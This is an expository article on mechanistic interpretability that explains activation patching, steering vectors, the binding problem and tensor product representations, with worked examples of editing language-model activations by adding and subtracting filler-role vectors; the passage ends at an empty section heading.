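# Editing the internal representations of language models as symbolic structures

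## Why the vectors inside a language model are hard to edit

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word is. It represents its intermediate results as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what those numbers encode and how the network uses them. One line of research treats the vectors as encoded symbolic structures, meaning sets of symbols placed in positions. For example, "doctor" could be in the position of a sentence's subject, and "clever" in the position of the adjective that describes the subject. Researchers change one symbol or one position inside the running network and check whether the output changes to match.

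The main recent work is *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* by McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026). In one of their examples, a network receives "the clever doctor helped the lawyer". They edit its vectors to move "clever" from the subject to the object, and the network then behaves as if it had received "the doctor helped the clever lawyer", although the text itself is unchanged. This is surprising because the vectors look nothing like sentences. Linguists draw a sentence as a tree with words at its tips. Beside such a tree, McCoy and colleagues print a network vector that begins 0.15164, 0.30177, −0.016763 and has no visible place for a subject or an adjective.

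### Tokens, layers and activations

Most current language models are networks called transformers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) divides their operation into five steps. First, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and gives each one its number in a fixed vocabulary; "cat" might become 1777. Second, a lookup table replaces each number with a vector learned in training. Third, a stack of layers transforms the vectors in turn. Each layer mixes in information from other tokens through attention, a mechanism that computes how much each of them should contribute. Fourth, a matrix turns the final vector into one score (a logit) for every entry in the vocabulary, and a function converts the scores into probabilities. Fifth, the program picks a token, say "sleeps", adds it to the text and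 starts over.

An activation, or hidden state, is the vector that the network computes for one token at one layer. For the input "Dogs jump.", each layer typically produces three activations, one for each word and one for the full stop. In the language models discussed here, information flows only forwards through the text, so the activation for "Dogs" cannot depend on "jump", but the activation for the full stop can depend on both words.

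Even a small language model produces many numbers for a short sentence. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the smaller of its two models 24 layers, activations of 2,880 numbers each and a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. Across those 24 layers, the six tokens of "The spy helped the poet." produce 414,720 numbers. McCoy and colleagues, who study this model more closely than any other, count 25 layers, presumably because they include the initial lookup. In the seven language models they study, activations range from 1,600 to 5,376 numbers in length.

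To change an activation, a researcher runs the model up to a chosen layer, overwrites the vector there and lets the remaining layers compute from the new values. The input text and the model's learned parameters stay the same, so any difference in the output must come from the overwritten vector. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, describe this as an indirect effect, which is the change in some measure of the output, such as the probability of a given word, when the intermediate quantity is set to a different value than in a normal run. They report that such interventions became more common from about 2017, partly because of doubts about an older technique, probing. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to detect some property from the activations, and it can succeed even if the model doesn't use that property. Lee, Canby and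 colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, likewise distinguish between whether a model forms a representation and whether it uses it, and only an intervention provides evidence of use.

### Patching and steering

Activation patching replaces an activation from one input with the matching activation from another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one activation with its saved counterpart. If the score for "Paris" goes up and the score for "Rome" goes down, that activation carried information about the landmark. What the patch tests depends on the other prompt. Activations from "Il Colosseo è dentro",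 for example, would test for information about the language, since the landmark stays the same. Researchers usually repeat the procedure over many places. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters in words, patches every layer and every token, copying activations from a clean prompt into a run on a corrupted one with a different word or target letter. The score for each patch is (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted), where 1 means the patch fully restored the model's performance and 0 means it had no effect.

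Steering adds a fixed vector to the activations to push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes two standard recipes. Activation Addition takes one pair of contrasting prompts, subtracts the activations of one from those of the other at a single layer, and adds the difference at one token while the model generates text. Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many such pairs. In the notation of *AutoLexSteer* (2026), the steering vector δ is the mean activation over the positive prompts minus the mean over the negative ones, and the edited activation is h′ = h + αδ, where α sets the strength. The two sets of prompts rarely differ in the intended concept alone. They may also differ in length, syntax or answer format, and δ then contains those differences too. Braun tested Contrastive Activation Addition on 36 sets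 of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, and found that its effect varied considerably between questions and between behaviours. It was more dependable where the activation differences from individual prompt pairs pointed in similar directions.

Both techniques take their edit from the model's activations on other inputs, as McCoy and colleagues point out. This is fine for many purposes, but it limits what an experiment can show. To make the model act as if "clever" described the lawyer, a researcher using patching has to write the sentence in which "clever" does describe the lawyer, run the model on it and copy the activations across. If the output changes, the copied activations contain the difference between the two sentences somewhere, but the experiment doesn't show how they encode it. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly note that patching between "Angela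 Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" identifies the parts of the model that deal with the person, but not the parts that deal with what the two prompts share. In a stricter test, the researcher would compute the edit from a theory of what the vector is made of, without running the model on the target sentence.

### Directions instead of single numbers

Mueller and colleagues cite many cases in which a feature that makes sense to humans corresponds to no neuron (a single entry in the vector) and to no group of neurons. These cases are evidence against the simplest theory, that certain entries record the subject of the sentence and a researcher need only find and overwrite them. Single neurons are practical to study because researchers can check each one in turn, but they can't check every group, since a vector of 2,880 entries has 2 to the power 2,880 subsets, a number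 867 digits long.

A vector can be orderly even when no single entry means anything on its own. Suppose a network encodes a pair of letters as two numbers, with A = 1, B = 2 and C = 3, so that CA becomes [3, 1]. The second number holds the second letter, and changing it to 2 gives CB. Now suppose the network stores the sum and the difference of those numbers instead. CA becomes [4, 2] and CB becomes [5, 1]. Changing the second letter now changes both entries, and neither entry alone gives that letter. The vector still contains the same information, and raising the second letter by one step always adds [1, −1], whatever the first letter is. McCoy and colleagues make this point geometrically, showing that stretching and rotating a space hides its organisation from a human reader, though the network can still use it. Their edits therefore change every number in an activation, each by a precise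 amount.

The direction stays constant in the toy case, and the most widespread theory of what activations contain is based on directions. According to this theory, the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents concepts as directions in the space of possible activations. Zhang and McCoy (2026) state one version formally in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*: an activation h is the sum of the vectors for the concepts it encodes, with one vector per concept. McCoy and colleagues give a two-dimensional example. If the vector for "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and the vector for "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], then the vector for "dogs jump" is [2.6, 1.5]. On this account, a precise edit looks easy. Subtracting the vector for "dogs" and adding the vector for "cats" would change "dogs jump" to "cats jump".

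A fair amount of evidence supports some form of the hypothesis that language models represent features as linear directions. Early work on word vectors found that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". In 2024 researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a direction in its model Claude 3 Sonnet that represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they amplified it, the model's text kept returning to the bridge. But Lee and colleagues show that such results depend heavily on how one defines the concepts. When researchers trained linear probes on a network that had learned the board game Othello, the probes could tell white stones from black ones only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, but probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99 per cent. The strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are linear directions, already has counterexamples: some transformers represent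 the days of the week in a circle, and some recurrent networks (an older design that takes in a text one token at a time) encode a token's position in nested shells. The weak form, that some features are linear, is consistent with these cases, but only because hardly anything could refute it. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and data whenever they make such a claim.

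Even where concepts are linear, their vectors can overlap. A network can store more features than its activations have dimensions, which is called superposition. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) explains that this works as long as few features are active at once and their vectors are nearly perpendicular. Taking the dot product of the activation and a feature's vector then gives the feature's strength, but only approximately. Because the vectors overlap, editing an activation along one feature's direction also slightly changes other features. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) adds that a direction estimated from a limited set of contrasting examples may also capture whatever else varied with the concept.

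### The binding problem

A more basic difficulty would remain even if every concept had its own clean direction, because addition ignores order. The vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" have the same sum in any order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" receive the same encoding. The same is true of 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, and of "if P, then Q" and "if Q, then P". Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of a duck perched on a capybara, which has the same sum as a capybara perched on a duck. Cognitive scientists and neuroscientists call this the binding problem, the problem of how a network or a brain keeps track of which features belong together. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) gives the example of a network in which one set of units encodes colour and another encodes shape. A red apple beside a green pear then activates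 exactly the same units as a green apple beside a red pear.

Swapping the two animals in "cats chase dogs" means subtracting "cats" and "dogs" from their old places and adding them back in their new ones. In a plain sum of word vectors, these four terms cancel, so the edit leaves the vector unchanged.

Present-day language models can clearly distinguish between different word orders, whether or not Greff and colleagues were right in 2020 that existing networks could not bind information flexibly, and that this was why they generalised so much worse than people. In experiments by McCoy and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b turned active sentences into passive ones with 94 per cent accuracy, which it could not have done without representing who did what to whom. Its activations must therefore contain more than a sum of word vectors.

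One way to fix this is to keep the sum but replace the single vector for "cats" with two unrelated ones, one for cats-as-subject and one for cats-as-object. The two sentences then have different representations, and the swap has an effect. But the network needs many more vectors. With the vocabulary of gpt-oss-20b and only a hundred positions, it would need some 20 million, compared with about 201,000 if words and positions had separate vectors. Zhang and McCoy call the number that natural language would require "hopelessly large". This objection is not conclusive, because superposition allows a network to hold far more features than it has dimensions. McCoy and colleagues go no further than calling the scheme unlikely before they turn to experiments.

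The other cost seems to me the heavier one for editing.

If each pair of word and role has its own vector, then the vector for cats-as-subject holds no information about cats-as-object or dogs-as-subject, and the theory can't predict the vector for a combination that nobody has measured. Someone who has examined a thousand sentences with "scientist" as the object still doesn't know which vector to add when an edit calls for "scientist" as the subject.

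Finally, attention copies information about a word into the activations of later tokens, so traces of "clever" turn up in the activations for "doctor", "helped" and the full stop. Wattenberg and Viégas illustrate how this could affect an edit with a hypothetical layer that adds to each token's vector a transformed copy of the previous token's vector, t′ = t + A·t_prev, where A is a fixed matrix. If v is the direction for toxic language, the next layer contains two directions for toxicity, v for the current word and Av for the word before it. A researcher who finds and subtracts only one of these "echo" vectors leaves the other in place, and the one that best predicts toxic output need not be the one that best controls it. The example is hypothetical, but it relies on ordinary attention. An edit to the structure of a sentence may therefore have to change many activations at once, each in a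 different way.

McCoy and colleagues propose that networks combine one set of vectors for words, called fillers, with another for positions, called roles, so they don't need a separate vector for every combination. A single multiplication rule binds any filler to any role, and the network adds up the results. If this is right, a researcher can calculate the vectors for "clever" as the subject's adjective and as the object's adjective, then subtract the first and add the second in every activation that, according to the theory, contains a trace of the word. The researcher can then test whether changing that one part of the proposed structure changes the model's output in just the way the structure predicts.

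## The algebra of roles and fillers

McCoy and colleagues combine words with positions using a multiplication rule that Smolensky proposed in 1990, in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*. He intended it as a way to design neural networks that could hold symbolic structures. Applying the rule produces a tensor product representation, or TPR. In their 2026 paper, McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, hypothesize that training may lead networks to the same kind of representation even when nobody designed them to use it.

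### Binding words to positions

In a TPR, every filler has a vector f and every role has a vector r. Binding them means taking their outer product f ⊗ r. This is a matrix (a table of numbers) in which the entry in row a and column b is the a-th number of f times the b-th number of r. The matrix for the whole structure is the sum over its filler-role pairs:

T = Σ f_i ⊗ r_i

In a two-dimensional example, the fillers are cat = (1, 0), dog = (0, 1) and bird = (1, 1), and the roles are subject = (1, 0) and object = (1, 1). A filler and a role can have the same numbers without confusion because fillers determine the rows of the matrix and roles determine the columns. With a semicolon between rows, cat ⊗ subject is [1, 0; 0, 0] and dog ⊗ object is [0, 0; 1, 1]. The matrix for "cat subject, dog object" is their sum, T = [1, 0; 1, 1].

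Swapping the animals gives dog ⊗ subject = [0, 0; 1, 0] and cat ⊗ object = [1, 1; 0, 0], which add up to [1, 1; 1, 0]. The swap changes the matrix but not the plain sum of the words, cat + dog = (1, 1). (With these vectors the sum also equals bird, so a network that only added up words would represent a cat and a dog the same way as a single bird.) The difference between the two matrices is (dog − cat) ⊗ (subject − object), which is zero only if the two words have the same vector or the two roles do. A plain sum of words amounts to giving every role the same vector.

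### Reading a filler back out

The inverse operation, unbinding, recovers the filler in a given role. It relies on the fact that multiplying f ⊗ r by a vector u gives f scaled by the dot product r · u. Suppose that for role r_j there is a vector u_j whose dot product with r_j is 1 and whose dot product with every other role is 0. Then every term but one drops out of the sum:

T u_j = Σ f_i (r_i · u_j) = f_j

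In the example, the subject's unbinding vector (a, b) must satisfy a = 1 and a + b = 0, so it is (1, −1). The object's must satisfy a = 0 and a + b = 1, so it is (0, 1). Multiplying T by (1, −1) gives (1, 0), the vector for cat, and multiplying it by (0, 1) gives (0, 1), the vector for dog.

A role vector can serve as its own unbinding vector only if the roles are orthonormal, meaning perpendicular to one another and of length 1. The roles here are not, so multiplying T by subject = (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is bird, a word that isn't in the sentence. *Tensor Product “Variable Binding” and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Penn's lecture slides on Smolensky's paper, links orthonormality to Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between units that are active together. It links linear independence, a weaker condition that also allows recovery, to the Widrow-Hoff rule, which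 corrects connections in proportion to the error they produce.

Role vectors are linearly independent if none of them is a weighted sum of the others. As Zhang and McCoy explain, exact unbinding vectors exist if and only if the role vectors are linearly independent, and inverting the matrix of role vectors produces them. Role vectors can't be linearly independent if there are more roles than entries in each vector. Otherwise, vectors with arbitrary values will almost certainly be linearly independent, so Zhang and McCoy always use role vectors with more entries than there are roles.

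Adding a third role to the example shows what happens when the roles are not linearly independent. Let verb = (0, 1). Now object = subject + verb, so "cat as object" has the same matrix, [1, 1; 0, 0], as "cat as both subject and verb", and no calculation can tell them apart. The subject also no longer has an exact unbinding vector, because any vector whose dot product with object and verb is zero also has a dot product of zero with subject. The best least-squares approximation is (2/3, −1/3). Applied to T, it gives (2/3, 1/3), a mixture of two parts cat to one part dog, and the nearest of the three words is still cat. McCoy and colleagues also note that unbinding can be highly accurate in practice without linear independence. However, the margin for error shrinks as a structure gains words, because more of them can mix into the result of each unbinding.

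The effect is visible in a trained network. In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) studied a recurrent network that reversed lists of up to six digits and encoded each list in 60 numbers. They fitted TPRs to these encodings and fed the TPRs to the rest of the network instead of the originals. With role vectors of six entries, enough for six independent positions, the output was still correct for 99 per cent of lists. This share fell to 67 per cent with five entries, 37 with four and 14 with three. The filler vectors grew from 10 entries to 20 over the same steps, so a lack of room for the digits can't explain the fall.

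### From matrices to activations

A TPR is a matrix and an activation is a vector, so the theory needs one more step before it applies to a real network. McCoy and colleagues turn the matrix into a vector by multiplying it by a further matrix W and adding a vector b:

h = W(Σ f_i ⊗ r_i) + b

W acts on the entries of T laid end to end, and W and b are the same for every input.

W serves two purposes. First, it lets the activation have any length. Without W, that length would have to equal the length of the filler vectors times the length of the role vectors, so if the activation had 127 entries, a prime number, either the fillers or the roles would have to be single numbers. Second, W allows for the possibility that a network could contain exactly this structure with its entries in a different order, or in a rotated and stretched space. McCoy and colleagues compare W to the constant that converts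 a height in metres to one in feet. Their 2018 experiment on reversed lists shows that the second purpose matters even when the sizes fit. They tried all twelve ways of writing 60 as the length of a filler vector times the length of a role vector, and without W the network's output was correct for at most 0.1 per cent of lists.

With this extra freedom, the theory could still be false. W is linear and the same for every input, so it can't add anything to the activation that depends on two words jointly. The vector b can only account for what all the inputs have in common. Zhang and McCoy study sentences such as "the actor will see the chef.", which always contain the same "the", "will" and full stop, so they define roles only for the subject, verb and object, and let b account for the rest.

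To continue the example, let W have the rows (1, 0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0, 1) and (2, −1, 1, 0), and let b = (3, −1, 0, 2). Flattened into a vector, T is (1, 0, 1, 1). Multiplying by W gives (2, 1, 2, 3), and adding b gives the activation (5, 0, 2, 5). No single entry of this activation represents the subject or the object.

### Editing by subtraction and addition

Replacing the dog with a bird means subtracting dog ⊗ object from T, which leaves [1, 0; 0, 0], and adding bird ⊗ object = [1, 1; 1, 1]. The result is [2, 1; 1, 1]. Unbinding the object with (0, 1) now gives (1, 1), the bird. Unbinding the subject with (1, −1) still gives (1, 0), the cat, even though the top left entry, the only one the cat contributed to, has changed from 1 to 2. The dot product of object and (1, −1) is zero, so adding any x ⊗ object to T doesn't affect the result of unbinding the subject.

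The same edit works on the activation. W turns dog ⊗ object into (1, 1, 1, 1) and bird ⊗ object into (2, 2, 3, 2), so the edited activation is

(5, 0, 2, 5) − (1, 1, 1, 1) + (2, 2, 3, 2) = (6, 1, 4, 6)

This is exactly the vector that W and b produce for "cat subject, bird object". The edit changed all four numbers without using b.

Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, introduced this procedure for trained networks under the name constituent surgery. Write target(Q,M,Z) for the activation that a network computes for the list Q, M, Z, and TPR(3rd:Z) for W(Z ⊗ 3rd), the fitted vector for Z in third position. If the network's activations are approximately TPRs, then

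target(Q,M,Z) ≈ TPR(1st:Q) + TPR(2nd:M) + TPR(3rd:Z) + b

target(Q,M,U) ≈ TPR(1st:Q) + TPR(2nd:M) + TPR(3rd:U) + b

Subtracting the first line from the second removes Q, M and b, which appear in both, and leaves only the difference between the two third letters. Moving target(Q,M,Z) to the other side gives the edit equation:

target(Q,M,Z) − TPR(3rd:Z) + TPR(3rd:U) ≈ target(Q,M,U)

The real activations on the left and right each already contain b once, so the edit does not need to add it.

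Errors in the fit can also cancel. Let e(Q,M,Z) be the part of the activation that the fitted TPR fails to capture. The edited vector still contains e(Q,M,Z), whereas the network's own activation for the new list would contain e(Q,M,U), so the edit is off by the difference between the two. Anything the TPR misses in the same way for both lists cancels out, so an edit can be accurate even where the TPR fits the whole activation rather poorly. Zhang and McCoy's TPRs accounted for about 74 per cent of the variance in gpt-oss-20b's activations at the full stop, and an edit leaves the remaining 26 per cent unchanged.

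Editing is also mathematically easier than reading. To unbind a filler from a real activation, a researcher must first invert W, which often can't be done exactly. In Zhang and McCoy's recurrent networks, the TPR matrices have 4,096 entries and the activations only 256, so infinitely many matrices lead to the same activation. Zhang and McCoy use an approximate inverse that damps the directions W almost erases, and they tune the amount of damping on a batch of 128 activations. This often works, though they offer no principled explanation of why. In one trial where both sizes were 400, the inverse recovered TPR matrices from the fitted vectors but not from the network's own activations, even though the two were closely correlated. Constituent surgery uses W only in the forward direction. It also doesn't need independent roles, because removing one product from a sum and adding another gives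 the right total whatever the role vectors are.

The edit equation also offers one explanation of why activation patching works. The theory predicts that the activations for "the linguist will see the student" and "the actor will see the student" differ by W((linguist − actor) ⊗ subject). Where this holds, Zhang and McCoy can calculate the patch from the fitted vectors instead of running the model on both sentences.

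### Changing a word and moving a word

Replacing Z with U in the third position is a filler edit, which changes the activation by W((U − Z) ⊗ 3rd). A role edit keeps the word but changes its role. To make "clever" describe the lawyer instead of the doctor, the researcher adds W(clever ⊗ (object adjective − subject adjective)) to the activation. The algebra is the same for both kinds of edit, but role edits need more care.

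The new position may already be filled. In the example, moving the cat from subject to object without moving the dog produces cat ⊗ object + dog ⊗ object = [1, 1; 1, 1]. The subject is then empty, and the object is cat + dog, which is the same vector as bird. In the sentence about the doctor and the lawyer, the object has no adjective, so "clever" moves into a free position. If both positions are filled, the edit has to swap the two words.

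The other problem is that one edit can change the roles of symbols that the researcher meant to leave alone. If a letter's role is its position from the left, inserting a letter at the front of a list changes the roles of all the others. Replacing a filler can do the same when roles depend on the surrounding words. Soulos and colleagues worked with a network that translated commands such as "jump opposite left" into sequences of actions. When replacing one word changed the roles of others, they updated their filler-role pairs too. They never replaced "and" or "after", because these words affect so many roles in the rest of the command.

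### Editing with the wrong role

The edit equation gives the intended result only if the assumed roles are correct. For example, a researcher might wrongly believe that the dog is the subject when the representation has the cat as subject and the dog as object. The table compares the correct edit with two mistaken ones.

| Subtract | Add | Matrix | Subject reads | Object reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
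| dog as object | bird as object | [2, 1; 1, 1] | (1, 0) = cat | (1, 1) = bird |
| dog as subject | bird as object | [2, 1; 1, 2] | (1, −1) = cat − dog | (1, 2) = dog + bird |
| dog as subject | bird as subject | [2, 0; 1, 1] | (2, 0) = cat + bird − dog | (0, 1) = dog |

If only the subtraction uses the wrong role, the residue is dog ⊗ (object − subject) = [0, 0; 0, 1]. The object position then contains both the dog and the bird, and the subject position contains a negative dog. If the subtraction and the addition both use the wrong role, the object position still contains the dog and not the bird, and the residue is (bird − dog) ⊗ (subject − object). In general, the residue is a filler, or a difference between fillers, times the difference between the true role and the assumed one, so a small error in a fitted role vector leaves a small residue.

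The effect of these residues on the output depends on how the rest of the network decodes the vector. If it decodes to the nearest word, (1, −1) gives cat and (1, 2) gives bird, so the edit with the wrong subtraction still succeeds. The edit that is wrong throughout gives cat and dog, the same output as with no edit. A correct output is therefore good evidence that the residue was small enough to ignore, but weaker evidence that the roles were exactly right.

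Some wrong roles leave no residue. In lists of exactly three letters, "third from the left" and "last" name the same position, so an edit based on either subtracts and adds the same vectors. The two roles refer to different positions only when the length of the list varies.

### Why vector analogies hold

The cancellation behind the edit equation also explains vector analogies like "king" minus "man" plus "woman". Zhang and McCoy use lists of digits. Going from 2 1 7 to 2 5 7 replaces a 1 with a 5 in second position, and so does going from 3 1 0 to 3 5 0. If activations are TPRs, both steps add the same vector, W((5 − 1) ⊗ 2nd), where 5 and 1 stand for the digits' vectors. Rearranging gives

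target(2,1,7) − target(3,1,0) + target(3,5,0) = target(2,5,7)

The three signed b terms on the left add up to a single b, which matches the right side. In the animal example, replacing the dog with a bird changed the activation by (1, 1, 2, 1). Making the subject a bird instead of a cat takes the activation from (6, 0, 2, 6) to (7, 1, 4, 7), which is the same change.

A network need not satisfy this identity. There are 17,576 lists of three letters, and a network with enough nonlinear processing could give each one an unrelated vector. In a TPR with left-to-right roles, the vectors for the 78 pairs of letter and position, together with b, determine the vectors for all 17,576 lists. Even a small departure from this form breaks the identity. For example, if a network added an extra component whenever a cat and a dog appeared together, the effect of replacing the dog would depend on whether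 the other animal was a cat.

An identity can also fail because the network uses different roles. With left-to-right roles, a TPR must satisfy

TPR(Q,M,Z) − TPR(Q,S) + TPR(V,S) = TPR(V,M,Z)

If roles are counted from the right, Q is third from last in the longer list but second from last in the shorter one, so the Qs no longer cancel. The two sides differ by W((Q − V) ⊗ (third from last − second from last)). An edit that uses the wrong role leaves the same kind of residue.

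In 2018, McCoy and colleagues used this to test four networks that encode a sentence as a single vector. One of their equations was "I see now" − "I see" = "you know now" − "you know". It holds for left-to-right roles, because both sides reduce to "now" in third position, but not for right-to-left roles. They measured the distance between the two sides of each equation relative to the average distance between the vectors involved, so 0 would mean a perfect match. Averaged over the equations for each role scheme, the distances ranged from 0.24 to 0.56, so no network satisfied any set of equations exactly. All four came closest on the equations for bidirectional roles, which count positions from both ends.

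Zhang and McCoy's results on digit lists are much stronger, partly because their test is more lenient. An analogy passed if, of all the lists in the test, the correct list's vector was the most similar in direction to the left-hand side. In small recurrent networks, 99.2 per cent of analogies passed, though the candidates included the three input lists, which many earlier analogy tests left out. Zhang and McCoy also calculated the change directly from fitted fillers and roles. For ModernBERT, a model that turns sentences into vectors, these calculated changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.94 with the real ones (1 would mean the same direction).

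The identity and the edit equation require only that the network add up one vector per pair, so they would also hold if the vectors for cat-as-subject and cat-as-object were separate and unrelated. Multiplication adds a link between positions. In the example, bird = cat + dog, so bird ⊗ object must equal cat ⊗ object + dog ⊗ object. A researcher who has measured the cat and the dog in both positions, but the bird only as subject, can therefore calculate the vector for the bird as object: (1, 1, 2, 1) + (1, 1, 1, 1) = (2, 2, 3, 2), the vector used in the edit.

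This prediction is possible only because the three word vectors lie in a two-dimensional space. If all the filler vectors and all the role vectors were linearly independent, and activations had enough dimensions, W could map each filler-role pair to any vector. The TPR would then be equivalent to the scheme of separate vectors. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that a fitted TPR can degenerate in this way, so they also check whether their fits generalize to word-position combinations absent from the fitting data.

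## Fitting the structure and replacing whole representations

Researchers don't know a trained network's filler vectors, role vectors, W or b in advance, so they have to estimate them from the network's activations. McCoy and colleagues do this with a method called DISCOVER ("dissecting compositionality in vector representations"). They fit a TPR to the activations of the network under study, the target model, and then replace that model's own vectors with the fitted ones. If the model still gives the right output, the fitted vectors contain the information it needed from the originals.

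### The procedure

Their running example is a small recurrent network that reverses lists of one to six letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. An encoder converts the list into a single vector of 64 numbers, and a decoder produces the reversed list from that vector alone, so the vector must contain every letter and its position.

The researcher first chooses the fillers, here the letters, and a role scheme, which is a rule that assigns a role to every element of an input. Several schemes are plausible. Each letter and each role gets a vector of 20 numbers. These vectors, W and b all start with arbitrary values. For each of 50,000 lists, a program computes W(Σ f_i ⊗ r_i) + b, measures the error as the squared distance between the result and the encoder's own vector for that list, and adjusts all the values slightly to reduce the error. The program repeats this until the error stops falling.

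The test uses 5,000 other lists. The researcher computes their vectors from the fitted equation and gives these vectors to the decoder, which has had no further training. Approximation accuracy is the share of these lists for which the decoder gets every letter of the output right.

The equation can memorise little of its training lists, because with 21 roles it has about 26,600 adjustable values, most of them in W, while 50,000 vectors of 64 numbers contain 3.2 million. It is fitted only to produce vectors close to the encoder's, without checking whether the decoder gets the right answer from them.

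A fitted vector can differ from the real one and still lead to the right answer. Zhang and McCoy fitted vectors for six kinds of small recurrent network that copied or reversed lists. On average, the fitted vectors accounted for 94 per cent of the variance in the real ones, yet the decoders' output was correct for 99.97 per cent of lists, so the missing 6 per cent evidently mattered little to the decoders. But even a small error can ruin the output if it lies in a direction that the decoder depends on. For the full stops of three language models, the fits accounted for less of the variance, though always more than 60 per cent, and we can't tell from that figure alone whether the rest matters.

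In language models, activations sometimes contain a few entries with such extreme values that they dominate any measure of distance, even though the model's behaviour hardly depends on them. A fit that minimises squared error would concentrate on these entries. McCoy and colleagues therefore rescale every entry before fitting, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and reverse the rescaling before putting fitted vectors back into a language model. W and b could absorb this rescaling, so it affects which errors count most during fitting but not what the equation can express.

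### Five ways to assign roles to letters

The choice of role scheme is the main hypothesis in each fit. The table uses the list Q M Z C to illustrate the five schemes that McCoy and colleagues tried on letter lists.

| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C | Roles in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | first | second | third | fourth | 6 |
| Right-to-left | fourth from last | third from last | second from last | last | 6 |
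| Bidirectional | 1st of 4 | 2nd of 4 | 3rd of 4 | 4th of 4 | 21 |
| Neighbours | between edge and M | between Q and Z | between M and C | between Z and edge | 729 |
| Bag of words | present | present | present | present | 1 |

A bidirectional role gives a letter's position from both ends of the list, which is the same as giving its position and the list's length. Lists of one to six letters have 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21 such roles. In the neighbour scheme, which psychologists call Wickelroles, a letter's role is defined by what is on either side of it. Each side has one of 26 letters or the edge of the list, so there are 27 × 27 = 729 roles. The bag of words is again the plain sum, which ignores order.

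McCoy and colleagues trained ten copies of the reversing network, which differed only in their random starting values. With bidirectional roles, the lowest approximation accuracy among the ten was 99.98 per cent. The bag of words failed. Right-to-left roles did almost as well as bidirectional ones and left-to-right roles did poorly, which makes sense because the decoder has to start with the last letter.

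The bidirectional result doesn't show that the network keeps track of both ends. A fit can give "1st of 4" and "1st of 5" the same vector, in which case its roles work as left-to-right roles. A successful fit therefore contains what the decoder needs, but it may also contain distinctions the network never makes. McCoy and colleagues accept this because they want to know whether any TPR describes the network. To find the simplest one, they would have to remove distinctions one at a time until accuracy fell.

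### Earlier successes and failures

In 2018, McCoy and colleagues used the method in their experiments on digit lists, under an earlier name, Tensor Product Decomposition Network. They trained recurrent networks to copy, reverse, sort or interleave the lists. Interleaving means taking digits alternately from the two ends, so that 4 3 6 5 1 3 becomes 4 3 3 1 6 5. The table gives the approximation accuracy (then called substitution accuracy) in per cent, averaged over five networks for each task.

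| Task | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Neighbours | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 87 | 11 | 99 | 28 | 0 |
| Reverse | 6 | 99 | 100 | 18 | 0 |
| Interleave | 27 | 18 | 99 | 63 | 0 |
| Sort | 90 | 90 | 92 | 88 | 89 |

The roles that fit best depend on the network's task. Counting positions from the left suits copying, counting from the right suits reversing, and interleaving needs both. For sorting, where the original order doesn't matter, the bag of words fits about as well as any other scheme. The best roles also depend on the decoder's design. When the decoder built its output as a tree, roles based on tree positions fitted copying networks with 88 per cent accuracy and bidirectional roles with only 9 per cent, even though the encoder read the digits one by one from left to right.

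The method can also fail. One type of network encoded and decoded its lists in both directions at once, and no role scheme exceeded 18 per cent on copying. That network copied only 83 per cent of lists correctly, so it may never have learned a reliable way to represent order. Alternatively, it may have used roles that nobody tried.

Results were also weak on real sentences. McCoy and colleagues fitted TPRs to the four sentence networks from their analogy test. These networks have no decoder that writes out a list, so the researchers trained classifiers on the real vectors and checked how often the classifiers gave the same answer for the fitted ones. On three of the four tasks, including rating film reviews and recognising paraphrases, the bag of words matched the real vectors about as often as any structured scheme. The fourth task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another,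 contradicts it or does neither. For SPINN, the classifier gave the same answer 76 per cent of the time with tree positions and 58 per cent with the bag of words. For InferSent, the best structured schemes reached 77 per cent and the bag of words 71 per cent. For Skip-thought, no scheme exceeded 37 per cent. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the training tasks explained the weak results, because other researchers had done well on the inference task with a model that ignored word order.

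A further experiment limits what a good fit can show about multiplication. On networks that reversed lists, McCoy and colleagues replaced the outer product with the simpler operation of multiplying the filler and role vectors entry by entry. With right-to-left roles and vectors of 20 numbers, accuracy was 62 per cent, compared with 99 per cent for the outer product. With vectors of 60 numbers, both operations reached 99 per cent. The 2026 paper acknowledges that the other well-known ways of binding vectors are all special cases of a TPR followed by a suitable W. A good fit is therefore evidence for the whole family of binding methods, but it can't identify which one a network uses.

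### Learning the roles from the network

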